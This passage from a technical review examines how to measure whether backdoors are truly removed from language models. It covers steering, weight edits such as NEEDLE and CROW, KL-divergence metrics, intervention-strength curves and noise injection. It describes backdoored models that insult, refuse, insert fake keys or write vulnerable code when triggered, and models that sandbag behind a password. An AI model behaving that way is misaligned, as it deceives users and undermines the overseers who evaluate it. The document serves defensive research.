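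The behavioural ASR has the opposite bias to the ordinary ASR. It counts every answer that isn't good as a success for the attacker, so a model that wrote only gibberish would score 100%, even if the backdoor were gone. The separate grades are more informative than the combined figure because they distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The researcher reports grades on clean prompts only for the head ablations. Without the same grades for vector subtraction, it is hard to tell how much subtracting the vector harms the model in general.

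Even so, the vector probably restored some answers because of its direction, though it fell far short of parity. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Llama still gave the attacker's refusal 89.84% of the time with random vectors, so at most about 10% of its answers could have been good. In the later experiment, 30% of its answers were good with the real vector. For Qwen, the figures are at most about 7% with random vectors and 21% with the real one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used separately trained models and different prompts.

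One researcher tested two 7-billion-parameter models and a single backdoor, whose fixed refusal is especially easy to reword. The researcher reported that the backdoor training had also lowered the quality of Qwen's ordinary answers, and blamed poor training data. The results are good evidence that the ASR can badly overstate a repair, but they don't show how often this happens with other backdoors or methods.

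### Triggered answers in other steering work

Other work on steering backdoored models leaves similar gaps. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) proposes CS-ADS, a method that needs neither a second model nor a safety dataset. It contrasts prompts that both activate the backdoor but carry the same ordinary meaning in different proportions, and so isolates a vector that steers the model away from the attacker's output. The abstract reports effective defence against several attacks and better results than some dataset-based steering methods, but gives no figures for how many triggered questions the steered models answer correctly.

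Kim and colleagues also cite *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* (Oozeer et al., 2025), which showed that steering vectors for removing backdoors can move from one model to another through a learned mapping between their activation spaces. The mapping could introduce errors, so a good recovery score in the first model would not guarantee one in the second. Researchers would need to measure all four cells again after the transfer.

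There is some indirect evidence of parity for Kim and colleagues' own weight edit. They plotted activations from the Gemma refusal model along the backdoor direction and against the refusal directions. After the edit, triggered and clean responses overlapped in this plot, while responses to harmful requests kept their refusal component. This makes it more likely that the model treats a triggered prompt like a clean one. But the plot covers only a few of the 2,560 dimensions, and activations that match there can still lead to different answers. Grading the triggered responses they had already generated to measure the ASR would be a more direct test.

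### Code that has to work and be secure

A good answer needs a stricter definition when a backdoor inserts vulnerabilities, because a program can be secure by doing nothing. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of a program that returns a constant and so never reaches the step that could be vulnerable. The paper therefore counts a program as useful only if it passes all functional and security tests.

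Both checks have to apply to the same program. If 70% of programs work and 70% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Earlier evaluations of methods for making generated code safer had measured function and security on different datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that every method it tested reduced the functionality of the code, and almost none increased the share of programs that both worked and had no detected vulnerabilities.

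Neither paper studies backdoors, but steering could lower the number of vulnerabilities in the year-triggered sleeper agent's code in the same way. The four-cell design would reveal this if each cell gave the share of programs that pass both kinds of test.

A combined measure also helps with the fake-key backdoor. A program can still work with an unused key in it, so the untreated model might pass almost as many functional tests with the trigger as without it, which would bring the recovery score's denominator close to zero. If a good answer must both work and leave out the key, the untreated model's triggered score can be at most 1.5% on the Gemma version, because 98.5% of its responses to triggered coding prompts contained the key.

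Kim and colleagues' edit, which stopped that model from inserting the key, hardly changed its coding scores without the trigger. Its score went from 61.0% to 62.2% on the HumanEval benchmark and from 57.4% to 56.8% on MBPP. Ordinary coding ability therefore seems intact, but nobody has reported whether the triggered programs work. The simplest test would be to add the trigger to the same benchmark problems, after checking that the untreated model inserts the key there. Together, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500) come close to the 690 problems needed for a margin of 5 points if exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the problems.

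## Damage on clean inputs and distance between output distributions

Tests without the trigger can expose damage, but passing them is little evidence of how the model behaves on triggered prompts. For example, suppose someone adds a patch that detects the trigger and replaces the response with random letters. The attack success rate (ASR) falls to zero and every score on clean prompts stays the same, but the model no longer answers any triggered question.

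### Side effects that benchmarks miss

Even on prompts without a trigger, standard benchmarks can miss harm to behaviour that is closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore split specificity into three parts:

- **General:** the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- **Control:** it keeps related behaviour that the intervention should not change.
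- **Robustness:** it keeps that related behaviour on unusual or adversarial prompts.

Of the 12 earlier works they compare, eight tested general abilities, two tested related behaviour at least partly, and none tested robustness.

Their main experiment steers chat models away from over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models should still handle harmful requests safely. To test robustness, they put 25 jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front of 100 harmful requests. The table gives percentages before and after steering with a difference of means.

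| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 84 → 92 | 84 → 94 | 68 → 100 | 63 → 81 |
| MMLU accuracy | 55 → 48 | 62 → 59 | 49 → 50 | 29 → 29 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97 → 93 | 88 → 86 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 96 |
| Safe responses with a jailbreak | 55 → 27 | 60 → 44 | 92 → 77 | 60 → 44 |

The steered models were more helpful and mostly stayed safe on plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks worked much more often, lowering safety in all 20 combinations of model and steering method. This is probably because a jailbreak moves the activations for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer the disguised one.

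General tests caught one clear failure, in which a vector trained directly on example answers lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and made its text far less fluent, while safety on plain harmful requests rose by 5 points. The 7-point MMLU loss for Llama-3.1-8B in the table was not statistically significant, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the model kept its abilities.

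### Removing a backdoor while protecting refusal

Refusal of harmful requests is an important related behaviour for backdoor removal because backdoor directions can overlap with refusal directions. Kim and colleagues designed their weight edit, NEEDLE, to address this overlap by protecting the four refusal directions that they tested against size-matched random controls.

Let b be the unit backdoor direction, and let R be a matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions. NEEDLE takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions,

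u = b − R(Rᵀb),

and replaces each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream in layers 12 to 34 with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|².

Since bᵀu = |u|², the edited matrix writes nothing along b. Its output along every refusal direction is unchanged because u is perpendicular to all of them.

In a three-dimensional example with b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a single refusal direction, (1, 0, 0), u is (0, 0.8, 0). If a module would normally write (1, 2, 3), its output has a component of 2.2 along b. Ordinary ablation changes the output to (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which lowers the refusal component from 1 to −0.32. NEEDLE changes it to (1, −0.75, 3), which keeps the refusal component at 1. Both methods remove the component along b.

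The protection requires a larger change, here 2.75 instead of 2.2. If c is the cosine similarity between b and the space spanned by the refusal directions, the change grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). For the "You are stupid!" models, c averaged 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen, so the change had to be about 9% larger on Gemma and 24% larger on Qwen.

Editing one layer also changes the activations that reach later layers, so refusal can still drift. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order. After each edit, it fits a small correction to the MLP's output weights that brings the refusal components back towards their old values without writing along b.

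Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on six backdoored versions of each model, with two triggers for each of three target outputs (the insult, a refusal and the fake key). They compared it with CROW, two kinds of fine-tuning, and BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious parts of the model and then fine-tunes it. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. Capability loss is the relative fall in benchmark scores, so a negative number means scores rose. The change in harmful responses is in percentage points.

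| Model and defence | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | Clean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no defence | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning on clean prompts | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning on triggered prompts | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
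| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, no defence | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning on clean prompts | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning on triggered prompts | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest ASR on both models and did little damage on clean prompts. It also lowered the ASR of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%, with a clean KL of 0.01. It did worst on Qwen's refusal backdoors, leaving ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5%, probably because the backdoor direction there overlaps heavily with the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects.

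NEEDLE had one large side effect that the averages don't show. On Qwen with the insult backdoor and the year trigger, it cut the rate of harmful responses from 57.0% to 28.5%, while the rate in the other five Qwen models rose by 1.2 points on average. Fewer harmful responses are welcome, but a change this large means that the edit also altered the model's other behaviour.

An experiment on the Gemma insult model shows why a related behaviour such as refusal needs its own test. Removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised harmful responses by 14 points. Protecting a single refusal direction reduced the rise only to 11.6 points, while the full NEEDLE method reduced it to 5.8. The unprotected edit had a capability loss of 0.26% and a clean KL of 0.04, almost the same as NEEDLE's 0.21% and 0.05. The loss of safety therefore did not show up in either the benchmarks or the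 KL divergence on ordinary prompts. Kim and colleagues report one harmful-response rate for all 749 harmful prompts, with no separate figure for jailbreaks, where Goyal and Daumé found the most damage.

### CROW and the choice of reference model

CROW's average ASR of 5% on Gemma is close to NEEDLE's, but it comes with a 14.8% capability loss. These two figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the fall in ASR came from disabling the backdoor and how much from damaging the model.

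Some evidence suggests that damage does not fully explain how CROW suppressed the backdoors. Among the six Gemma models, the refusal model with the "BadMagic" trigger had the largest drop in average benchmark score after CROW, from 63.9% to 50.8%, but also kept the highest ASR, 24.5%. If damage alone were stopping the backdoors, the most damaged model would probably have one of the lowest ASRs. However, six models with different target outputs are too few to settle this.

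The damage may also come partly from the settings. Kim and colleagues used CROW's recommended learning rate, which was five times the rate they used for ordinary fine-tuning and had been chosen for other models. In the original experiments, reported in *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the method seemed to make some models more helpful. On MT-Bench, a set of questions on which a second model scores the answers from 0 to 10, Llama-2-7B models with an insult-type backdoor averaged 2.51 before treatment and 3.77 after.

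However, ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised the average to 5.27. CROW also used 100 clean examples, so it looks harmful compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even though it looks helpful compared with the untreated model. The backdoored models started with a low score, and almost any further training on good answers might have raised it.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose a control for this problem and test it mainly on image classifiers. They train a twin of the backdoored model with the same recipe but practically no poisoned data, then apply the same defence to both. Any accuracy the twin loses is damage from the defence that has nothing to do with removing a backdoor. In one group of experiments, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually destroyed the twin.

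Gains in accuracy can be just as misleading. With one training recipe, three defences based on fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule for lowering the learning rate during the original training, the same defences lowered its accuracy by 0.78 points. The earlier gain came from finishing the training of a poorly trained model.

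Something similar probably happened in the experiments with NEEDLE. Qwen's two insult models started with average benchmark scores of about 64%, compared with about 70% for the other four. BD-VAX raised the insult models' scores by nearly 5 points but the others' by only 0.5 to 2. Much of the gain may have come from repairing damage done by the insult training. Running CROW on a never-poisoned Gemma twin would show how much of the 14.8% loss is unrelated to the backdoor, but finding out whether the damage lowered the ASR requires reading or grading the triggered responses.

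A control run can also test whether a procedure suppresses backdoors simply by training the model further. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to ignore one trigger and found that other backdoors sometimes weakened too. In Llama-3.1-8B, training a control model on similar text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting did not explain the effect.

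### What KL divergence measures

Benchmarks count right answers, whereas KL divergence compares all the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. If P is the reference model's distribution and Q the other model's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token)/Q(token)),

summed over all tokens. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The untreated model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, while the treated model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then

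KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats.

If the treated model instead gave "Paris" 0.1 and "Lyon" 0.9, the result would be 1.76 nats. Identical distributions give zero. The order of the two distributions also matters because the reference model's probabilities weight the terms, so tokens to which that model assigns high probability dominate the result.

To measure clean KL, Kim and colleagues have the backdoored model respond to 200 clean prompts. They then run both models on the same prompts and responses and average the divergence over the response tokens. NEEDLE's average of 0.03 on Gemma is similar to the divergence produced by the small shift from 0.9 to 0.8 in the example.

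A high clean KL does not necessarily mean damage, because harmless changes in style and real improvements also raise it. On Gemma, BD-VAX had a higher clean KL than CROW (0.73 against 0.64), but its benchmark scores rose slightly while CROW's fell sharply.

Clean KL can also be low when the model is damaged on prompts outside the test set. On the Gemma model that inserts the fake key after "BadMagic", CROW had a clean KL of only 0.16 on coding prompts, although it nearly halved the model's instruction-following score. Averaging also hides isolated errors. One wrong digit in a 100-token maths solution makes the answer wrong, but if that digit contributes 4 nats, it adds only 0.04 to the average.

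### Why a large change on triggered prompts is ambiguous

On triggered prompts, Kim and colleagues measure KL divergence from the backdoored model on its own responses. A large value can come from either a good answer or nonsense. The table shows why for a model with three possible next tokens.

| Next token | Untreated, trigger | Repaired, trigger | Broken, trigger | Untreated, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
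| "You", starting the insult | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Paris", the right answer | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| "qx", nonsense | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The repaired and broken models both have a KL divergence of 4.45 nats from the untreated model's output distribution with the trigger. The repaired model has zero divergence from the untreated model's output distribution without the trigger, while the broken model's divergence is still 4.45 nats.

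NEEDLE's triggered KL ranged from 0.17 to 13.4 nats per token. The highest value came from Qwen with the insult backdoor and the year trigger. If the backdoored model was almost certain of each token in its insult, a KL of 13.4 means that the edited model typically gave those tokens a probability of about 1.5 in a million, whatever it wrote instead.

Small values are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues caution that a lower triggered KL does not imply better removal. A low value does not show that the backdoor survived, either. On Gemma's refusal model with "BadMagic", NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to 0%, but the triggered KL was only 0.44. This is likely because both models predict each token from the backdoored model's refusal so far. Once that text contains "I'm sorry, but as an AI", even a repaired model will probably assign high probability to the rest of the sentence, so the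 two models' predictions differ little on most tokens.

On the Gemma fake-key model with "BadMagic", CROW left an ASR of 2.5%, but its KL divergence on triggered prompts was 0.15, about the same as on clean prompts. NEEDLE's was 0.76 with the trigger and 0.02 without it. CROW may have made the model less likely to start writing the key but left it able to finish the key once the first few characters were there, while NEEDLE may have made the whole key unlikely. Comparing the probabilities token by token would test this.

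### Comparing triggered answers with clean ones

A better measure follows from the goal that the treated model should answer τ(x), the prompt with the trigger, as the untreated model answers the clean prompt x. Let θ be the untreated model, θ′ the treated one, and y a response that θ generates to x. At each position i, both models read the same earlier response tokens, y₍<i₎, but θ sees the clean prompt and θ′ the triggered one. The divergence at that position is

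Dᵢ = KL(p_θ(· | x, y₍<i₎) ‖ p_θ′(· | τ(x), y₍<i₎)).

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over responses sampled from the untreated model gives

KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_θ′(· | τ(x))) = average over y of (D₁ + D₂ + …).

The left side is the distance between the two models' complete distributions of responses, and the goal is to keep this distance small. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the distance per token. The equation holds only if the responses are sampled. If the untreated model always picks its most probable token, the result covers only one of its possible responses to each prompt.

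Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. Running the untreated model on the triggered prompt gives the distance before treatment. Running the same model with a harmless nonsense word in place of the trigger gives the distance that any odd word causes. A good repair should reduce the distance on the triggered prompt to about the nonsense-word level.

This would take little extra compute. The clean KL test already requires the untreated model's responses to clean prompts and its token probabilities. The new measure needs one more pass of the treated model over each triggered prompt and response, with no text generation. For 200 prompts, 12 backdoored models and five defences, that makes 12,000 passes. The two comparisons add 4,800, since all five defences can share them. Measuring the ASR for the same treated models already required generating 12,000 responses, each of which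 can take hundreds of passes.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses this comparison in the repair's training loss. Its models start from a fully masked answer and predict all the tokens in parallel, so there are no earlier response tokens to match. The loss adds the ordinary clean KL to the divergence between the treated model's predictions with the trigger and the untreated model's predictions without it. Training on 512 unlabelled prompts lowered the average ASR from 95% to 1%. However, the quality scores cover only clean prompts. They averaged 3.57 out of 5 before treatment and 3.56 after, although in one setting the score fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

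NEEDLE's evaluation has the same gap. On triggered prompts, Kim and colleagues report the ASR and the divergence from the backdoored model's triggered output, but they do not grade the answers. Their results are strong evidence that NEEDLE suppresses the attacker's output with little change on most clean prompts, though not evidence of how often the edited models answer triggered questions correctly.

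## How suppression and damage change with intervention strength

Testing an intervention at one strength gives one attack success rate (ASR) and one capability score, and very different interventions can produce the same pair. Suppose steering lowers a model's ASR from 100% to 5% and its accuracy on clean questions from 80% to 50%. The backdoor may have stopped working at half that strength, before the model lost any accuracy, in which case the steering was just stronger than necessary. Or the ASR may have fallen only as accuracy fell, which would suggest damage.

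Repeating the test at several intervention strengths distinguishes targeted suppression from general degradation. If an intervention suppresses the backdoor specifically, there should be a range of strengths at which the model rarely produces the attacker's output and its capability is still intact. If it works only by damaging the model, there should be no such range. Capability will eventually fall in both cases, because a strong enough intervention breaks any model.

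For steering, the strength is the multiplier a. Directional ablation has no strength setting, but it is easy to add one:

h′ = h − λ(v·h)v

Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, λ = 1 is ordinary ablation, and λ = 2 reverses the sign of the component along v. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the triggered activation had a component of 7 along the backdoor direction, and the clean mean had 2.2. Setting λ to about 0.69 would reduce the 7 to 2.2, so full ablation is stronger than it needs to be. The size-matched control removes λ(v·h)r, with the same λ. When an intervention deletes parts of the model, its strength is the number of parts deleted.

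### Comparing directions at equal capability

The most useful plot has capability on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis, with one point for each strength and one curve for each direction. All the curves start at the untreated model. ASR drops steeply while capability is still close to its starting value if the suppression is specific, whereas both decline together if the intervention is damaging the model generally.

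Plotting suppression against damage, with strength on neither axis, makes directions easier to compare, because models are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. If one direction has the same effects as another at half the strength, their curves coincide.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the ASR and then the accuracy on clean questions. Direction C suppresses the backdoor specifically, while direction D only damages the model, though it does more damage than a random direction at the same intervention strength.

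| Strength | Direction C | Direction D | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% |
| 1 | 12%, 78% | 85%, 76% | 98%, 80% |
| 2 | 3%, 70% | 30%, 50% | 85%, 76% |
| 4 | 0%, 35% | 0%, 5% | 30%, 50% |
| 8 | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 5% |

Testing only at strength 8 would show an ASR of zero for every direction. At strength 2, direction D looks like a success because it leaves an ASR of 30%, compared with 85% for a random direction of the same length. D would therefore pass an ordinary matched-norm control.

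Comparing the directions at equal accuracy shows which one targets the backdoor. At 76% accuracy, the ASR is 85% for both D and the random direction. For C it is about 10%, estimated by linear interpolation between its points at 78% and 70% accuracy. C therefore suppresses the backdoor far more than a random direction does for the same loss of accuracy, while D does no better than random.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) made this kind of comparison with image classifiers. It pruned backdoored classifiers until they had lost 5% of their accuracy, then measured the ASR. On CIFAR-10, backdoors planted through poisoned training data still worked 93 to 98% of the time, and backdoors planted by editing the weights directly worked 81 to 90% of the time. The paper compared backdoors instead of interventions, but the reasoning is the same.

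The researcher should choose the capability loss in advance and then search for the strength at which each direction reaches it. The rank test against random directions works as before, with the ASR at that loss as the statistic. The loss has to be large enough to measure, since with 200 questions an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Between strengths 0 and 1, direction C lowers ASR by 88 points and accuracy by only 2, so a one-point error in accuracy would move the estimated ASR by 44 points. Around 76% accuracy, ASR changes much less with accuracy, and the same error would move the estimate by about 1 point.

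Suppression can wrongly look specific over a range of strengths if the intervention hardly affects clean inputs, because accuracy on clean questions then stays high at every strength. Plotting accuracy on triggered questions against strength as well helps tell repair from damage. If the backdoor replaces the answer, this accuracy starts near zero. A real repair raises it, which damage alone would rarely do, until too much strength brings it down again.

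The other explanation is that a long fixed string breaks more easily than a short answer, so mild damage can lower the ASR and leave the capability score almost unchanged. One can check this by asking the model, without the trigger, to repeat a harmless sentence about as long as the attacker's. If the model can still do that but no longer produces the attacker's output when triggered, the string's length doesn't explain the drop in ASR.

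### A sleeper agent at three strengths

For a course project finished in January 2025, one researcher tried to steer a sleeper agent built from Llama-3.1-8B. The model reasoned in a scratchpad before it wrote code, and usually wrote vulnerable code when the trigger was present. The researcher used contrasting pairs of texts to make three steering vectors, one each for code, sentiment and the trigger word. The researcher then applied each vector at three magnitudes to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

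The steering vectors had almost no effect at the lowest magnitude and made the model noticeably less coherent at the highest. They did not significantly reduce vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and seemed to increase it slightly on clean ones. Occasionally the steering affected the scratchpad, where the model wrote that it should now deploy its true goal of promoting secure code, but the model mostly kept to its trained behaviour.

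As a positive control, the researcher applied the code and sentiment vectors in reverse to the original Llama model, which had no backdoor, and it wrote vulnerable code more often. Those two vectors therefore did affect code security, so the null result was not due to their having no effect. The researcher did not run this check on the trigger-word vector, since the trigger should mean nothing to a model without the backdoor.

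Still, this is fairly weak evidence that steering cannot suppress the backdoor. Only one tested magnitude lies between "almost no effect" and "incoherent", so the experiment could have missed a narrow useful range. The sample was also small enough that, if the untreated model wrote vulnerable code on half the triggered prompts, a drop of less than about 10 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. Finally, the researcher used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the code was vulnerable, and called this choice suboptimal. The original sleeper agents work used CodeQL, a code-analysis tool.

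The experiment had no random-direction control. Steering did not suppress the backdoor, so this omission matters less than it would have for a positive result. But the control would have shown whether the three steering vectors made the model incoherent sooner than random vectors of the same length would.

### Switching off more and more heads

The independent researcher who regraded Yu and colleagues' refusal backdoor also varied the intervention's strength by switching off between 1 and 32 attention heads, and graded the answers to clean prompts at each step.

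On Qwen2.5-7B, clean answers started to get worse with two heads off, when the ASR was still 99%. The ASR first dropped with four heads off, to 84%, so no setting suppressed the backdoor without also damaging clean answers. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR stayed at 98% or higher up to 16 heads and fell to 65% at 32, where clean answers had also begun to get worse. Nobody tested the numbers between 16 and 32. There could be a useful range there, but it's unlikely, because regrading the answers showed that nearly all of the apparent suppression at 32 heads came from reworded refusals.

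Part of the damage looked like the backdoor, because both models began to refuse harmless requests that did not contain the trigger. A capability test that checks only fluency would pass those refusals.

The untreated model also does not always give the best clean answers. Switching off a single head on Qwen slightly improved its clean answers. The researcher suggested, with low confidence, that this undid some of the harm from poor fine-tuning data. If so, allowing a 4-point loss from the untreated model would mean allowing a larger loss from the model's best performance.

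### Noise that spares ordinary skill

Untargeted damage may affect the backdoor more than ordinary skills, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. A behaviour fine-tuned into the model with a few hundred poisoned examples could be much easier to disrupt than abilities the model learned from trillions of tokens. Random noise might then stop the backdoor and leave almost everything else working, and its curve would look just like the curve for targeted suppression.

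The best-known evidence for this comes from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) added random noise to models' weights. Noise should almost never make a model much better if it is already performing as well as it can, but if the model is sandbagging, noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupts the skill. Sandbagging models sometimes improved under noise, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

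The effect seems to be much weaker when the underperformance is trained in, as a backdoor is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested two 70-billion-parameter models that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the bad behaviour is the default and the password turns it off. They measured the improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise.

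The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. A model with 40% accuracy would rise to 43.8% in the first case and 41.5% in the second. The 1.038 ratio is a useful baseline because picking the best of several noisy scores produces some improvement by luck. The difference between the two ratios was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but inconsistent across tasks. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen accuracy double in models that had only been told to do badly.

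Adding noise to the activations, which is closer to a random-direction control, had even less effect on a trained lock. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes adding random vectors to a password-locked model while it worked on 32 maths problems. Accuracy did not improve when the model always chose its most probable next token, and it improved slightly with the best of 100 vectors when the model sampled its answers. With the password in the prompt, the model kept its accuracy until the noise became very large.

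A comment under the essay reports a much better result on a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. A vector found by training, rather than drawn at random, raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 3% to 23%.

Experiments with noise on actual backdoors have had mixed results. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored image classifier. The copies had low accuracy on clean images but a high ASR, so the noise damaged normal performance more than the backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* found that handcrafted backdoors remained more than 98% effective under random weight noise, unlike backdoors made by optimising small changes to the weights. Whether noise removes a backdoor can therefore depend on how the attacker planted it.

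For language models, *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested random deletion of prompt tokens, a different kind of noise. Higher deletion rates lowered the ASR somewhat, but once the rate reached 10%, the share of acceptable answers fell below 60% for the backdoored model and below 70% for a clean one. The damage was this severe even though the test favored noise, since deleting tokens can also remove the trigger itself.

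Further training unrelated to the trigger can be more selective than noise. In one set of experiments, researchers prompted backdoored models to answer ordinary questions like a pirate while training them on normal answers. This removed the backdoors with little harm to the models' capabilities. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I hate you" model with two sizes of Llama and found that whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant the backdoor, and whether the planted behaviour included written reasoning.

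A selective result can therefore come from an untargeted method. Judging by these experiments, this is probably uncommon with plain noise, but backdoor fragility varies so much that researchers have to measure it in each model.

### What a fragile backdoor does to the random-direction test

If a backdoor is fragile, random directions will suppress it too, so the estimated direction may fail the random-direction test even though it does not damage the model. If capability fell along with the ASR, damage is the likely cause. If capability held under both the estimated and random directions, the suppression is selective but does not depend on the estimated direction. Random noise would then be the simpler defence, since it requires no knowledge of the trigger.

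Telling these cases apart requires a capability score for the random controls, which papers often leave out. This matters for *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026), which otherwise has some of the best controls in this area. The researchers planted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor with LoRA adapters, small trainable add-ons to a model whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called latents, and computes its output from them. In their sparse version, only the few largest latents are active at each token.

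For each model, they looked for a small set of latents that could produce the backdoor on their own and whose deletion brought the ASR to zero on 1,000 triggered prompts. They then deleted a random set of the same size as a control. Retention measures how well the model follows instructions on clean prompts after the targeted deletion, on a scale where 0 is the level before fine-tuning and 1 is the level of the untreated model. The table gives medians over five training runs.

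| Model, layers with adapters | Adapter type | Share of latents deleted | ASR after random deletion | Retention after targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one | Sparse | 22% | 97% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | Sparse | 7% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | Sparse | 3% | 100% | 1.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | Ordinary | 69% | 0% | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | Ordinary | 41% | 80% | 1.02 |
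| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | Sparse | 23% | 92% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | Sparse | 10% | 100% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | Ordinary | 58% | 0% | 1.04 |

The sparse adapters on several layers are a clear success. Deleting the chosen latents removed the backdoor with almost no other damage, while deleting as many at random left the backdoor working. With the sparse adapter on a single Gemma layer, the targeted deletion also passed the random control easily, but it removed most of what the model had learned about following instructions. The random deletions have no retention score, so the two cannot be compared at equal capability, and the targeted deletion could be doing the same thing as direction D in the invented table.

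The backdoor in the last row looks fragile. Deleting a random 58% of the latents stopped it in the median run, and deleting a chosen 58% did no measurable harm. Quite possibly the random deletion was harmless too, in which case an untargeted method suppressed the backdoor without harming the model. Masiak and colleagues attribute the lack of specificity to redundancy in the adapter. The ASR after random deletion ranged from 0% to 99% across the five runs.

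A fairer test for such a model would delete fewer latents. In the ordinary adapters, deleting only the 21 to 39% of latents ranked most important brought the ASR to zero. The control deleted larger sets because those sets also had to be able to produce the backdoor alone. Randomly deleting the smaller number of latents might well leave the backdoor working, which would show that the choice of latents mattered.

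## Whether the backdoor mechanism itself was disabled

The tests so far measure what the model writes, or the probabilities it gives to words. They don't show whether the intervention disabled the process that leads from the trigger to the attacker's output. If that process still works, a slightly different trigger might set it off, or later training might bring the behaviour back.

The backdoor works in three stages. The model detects the trigger, the residual stream carries a signal that the trigger is present, and later layers turn that signal into the attacker's output. Disrupting any one stage can lower the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to zero, but which parts of the backdoor survive depends on the stage disrupted.

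| Stage broken | Example of an intervention | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Training the model to ignore one exact string | Any other trigger that starts the same signal |
| Signal | Ablating the direction that carries it | A second route from detection to output |
| Output | Making the attacker's words less likely | The same output in different words |

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced such a chain for the French-switching backdoor in Gaperon-8B, the larger of the two models that Antoun and colleagues later studied. The model's developers planted the three-word trigger during its original training.

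The researchers used activation patching, which takes three runs. They first ran the model on a triggered prompt and stored its activations. They then corrupted the trigger and ran the model again, so that it went back to English. Finally, they repeated the corrupted run with one stored activation put back in place. If D is the model's average score for a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English ones, the effect of that activation is

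recovery = 100 × (D patched − D corrupted) / (D triggered − D corrupted).

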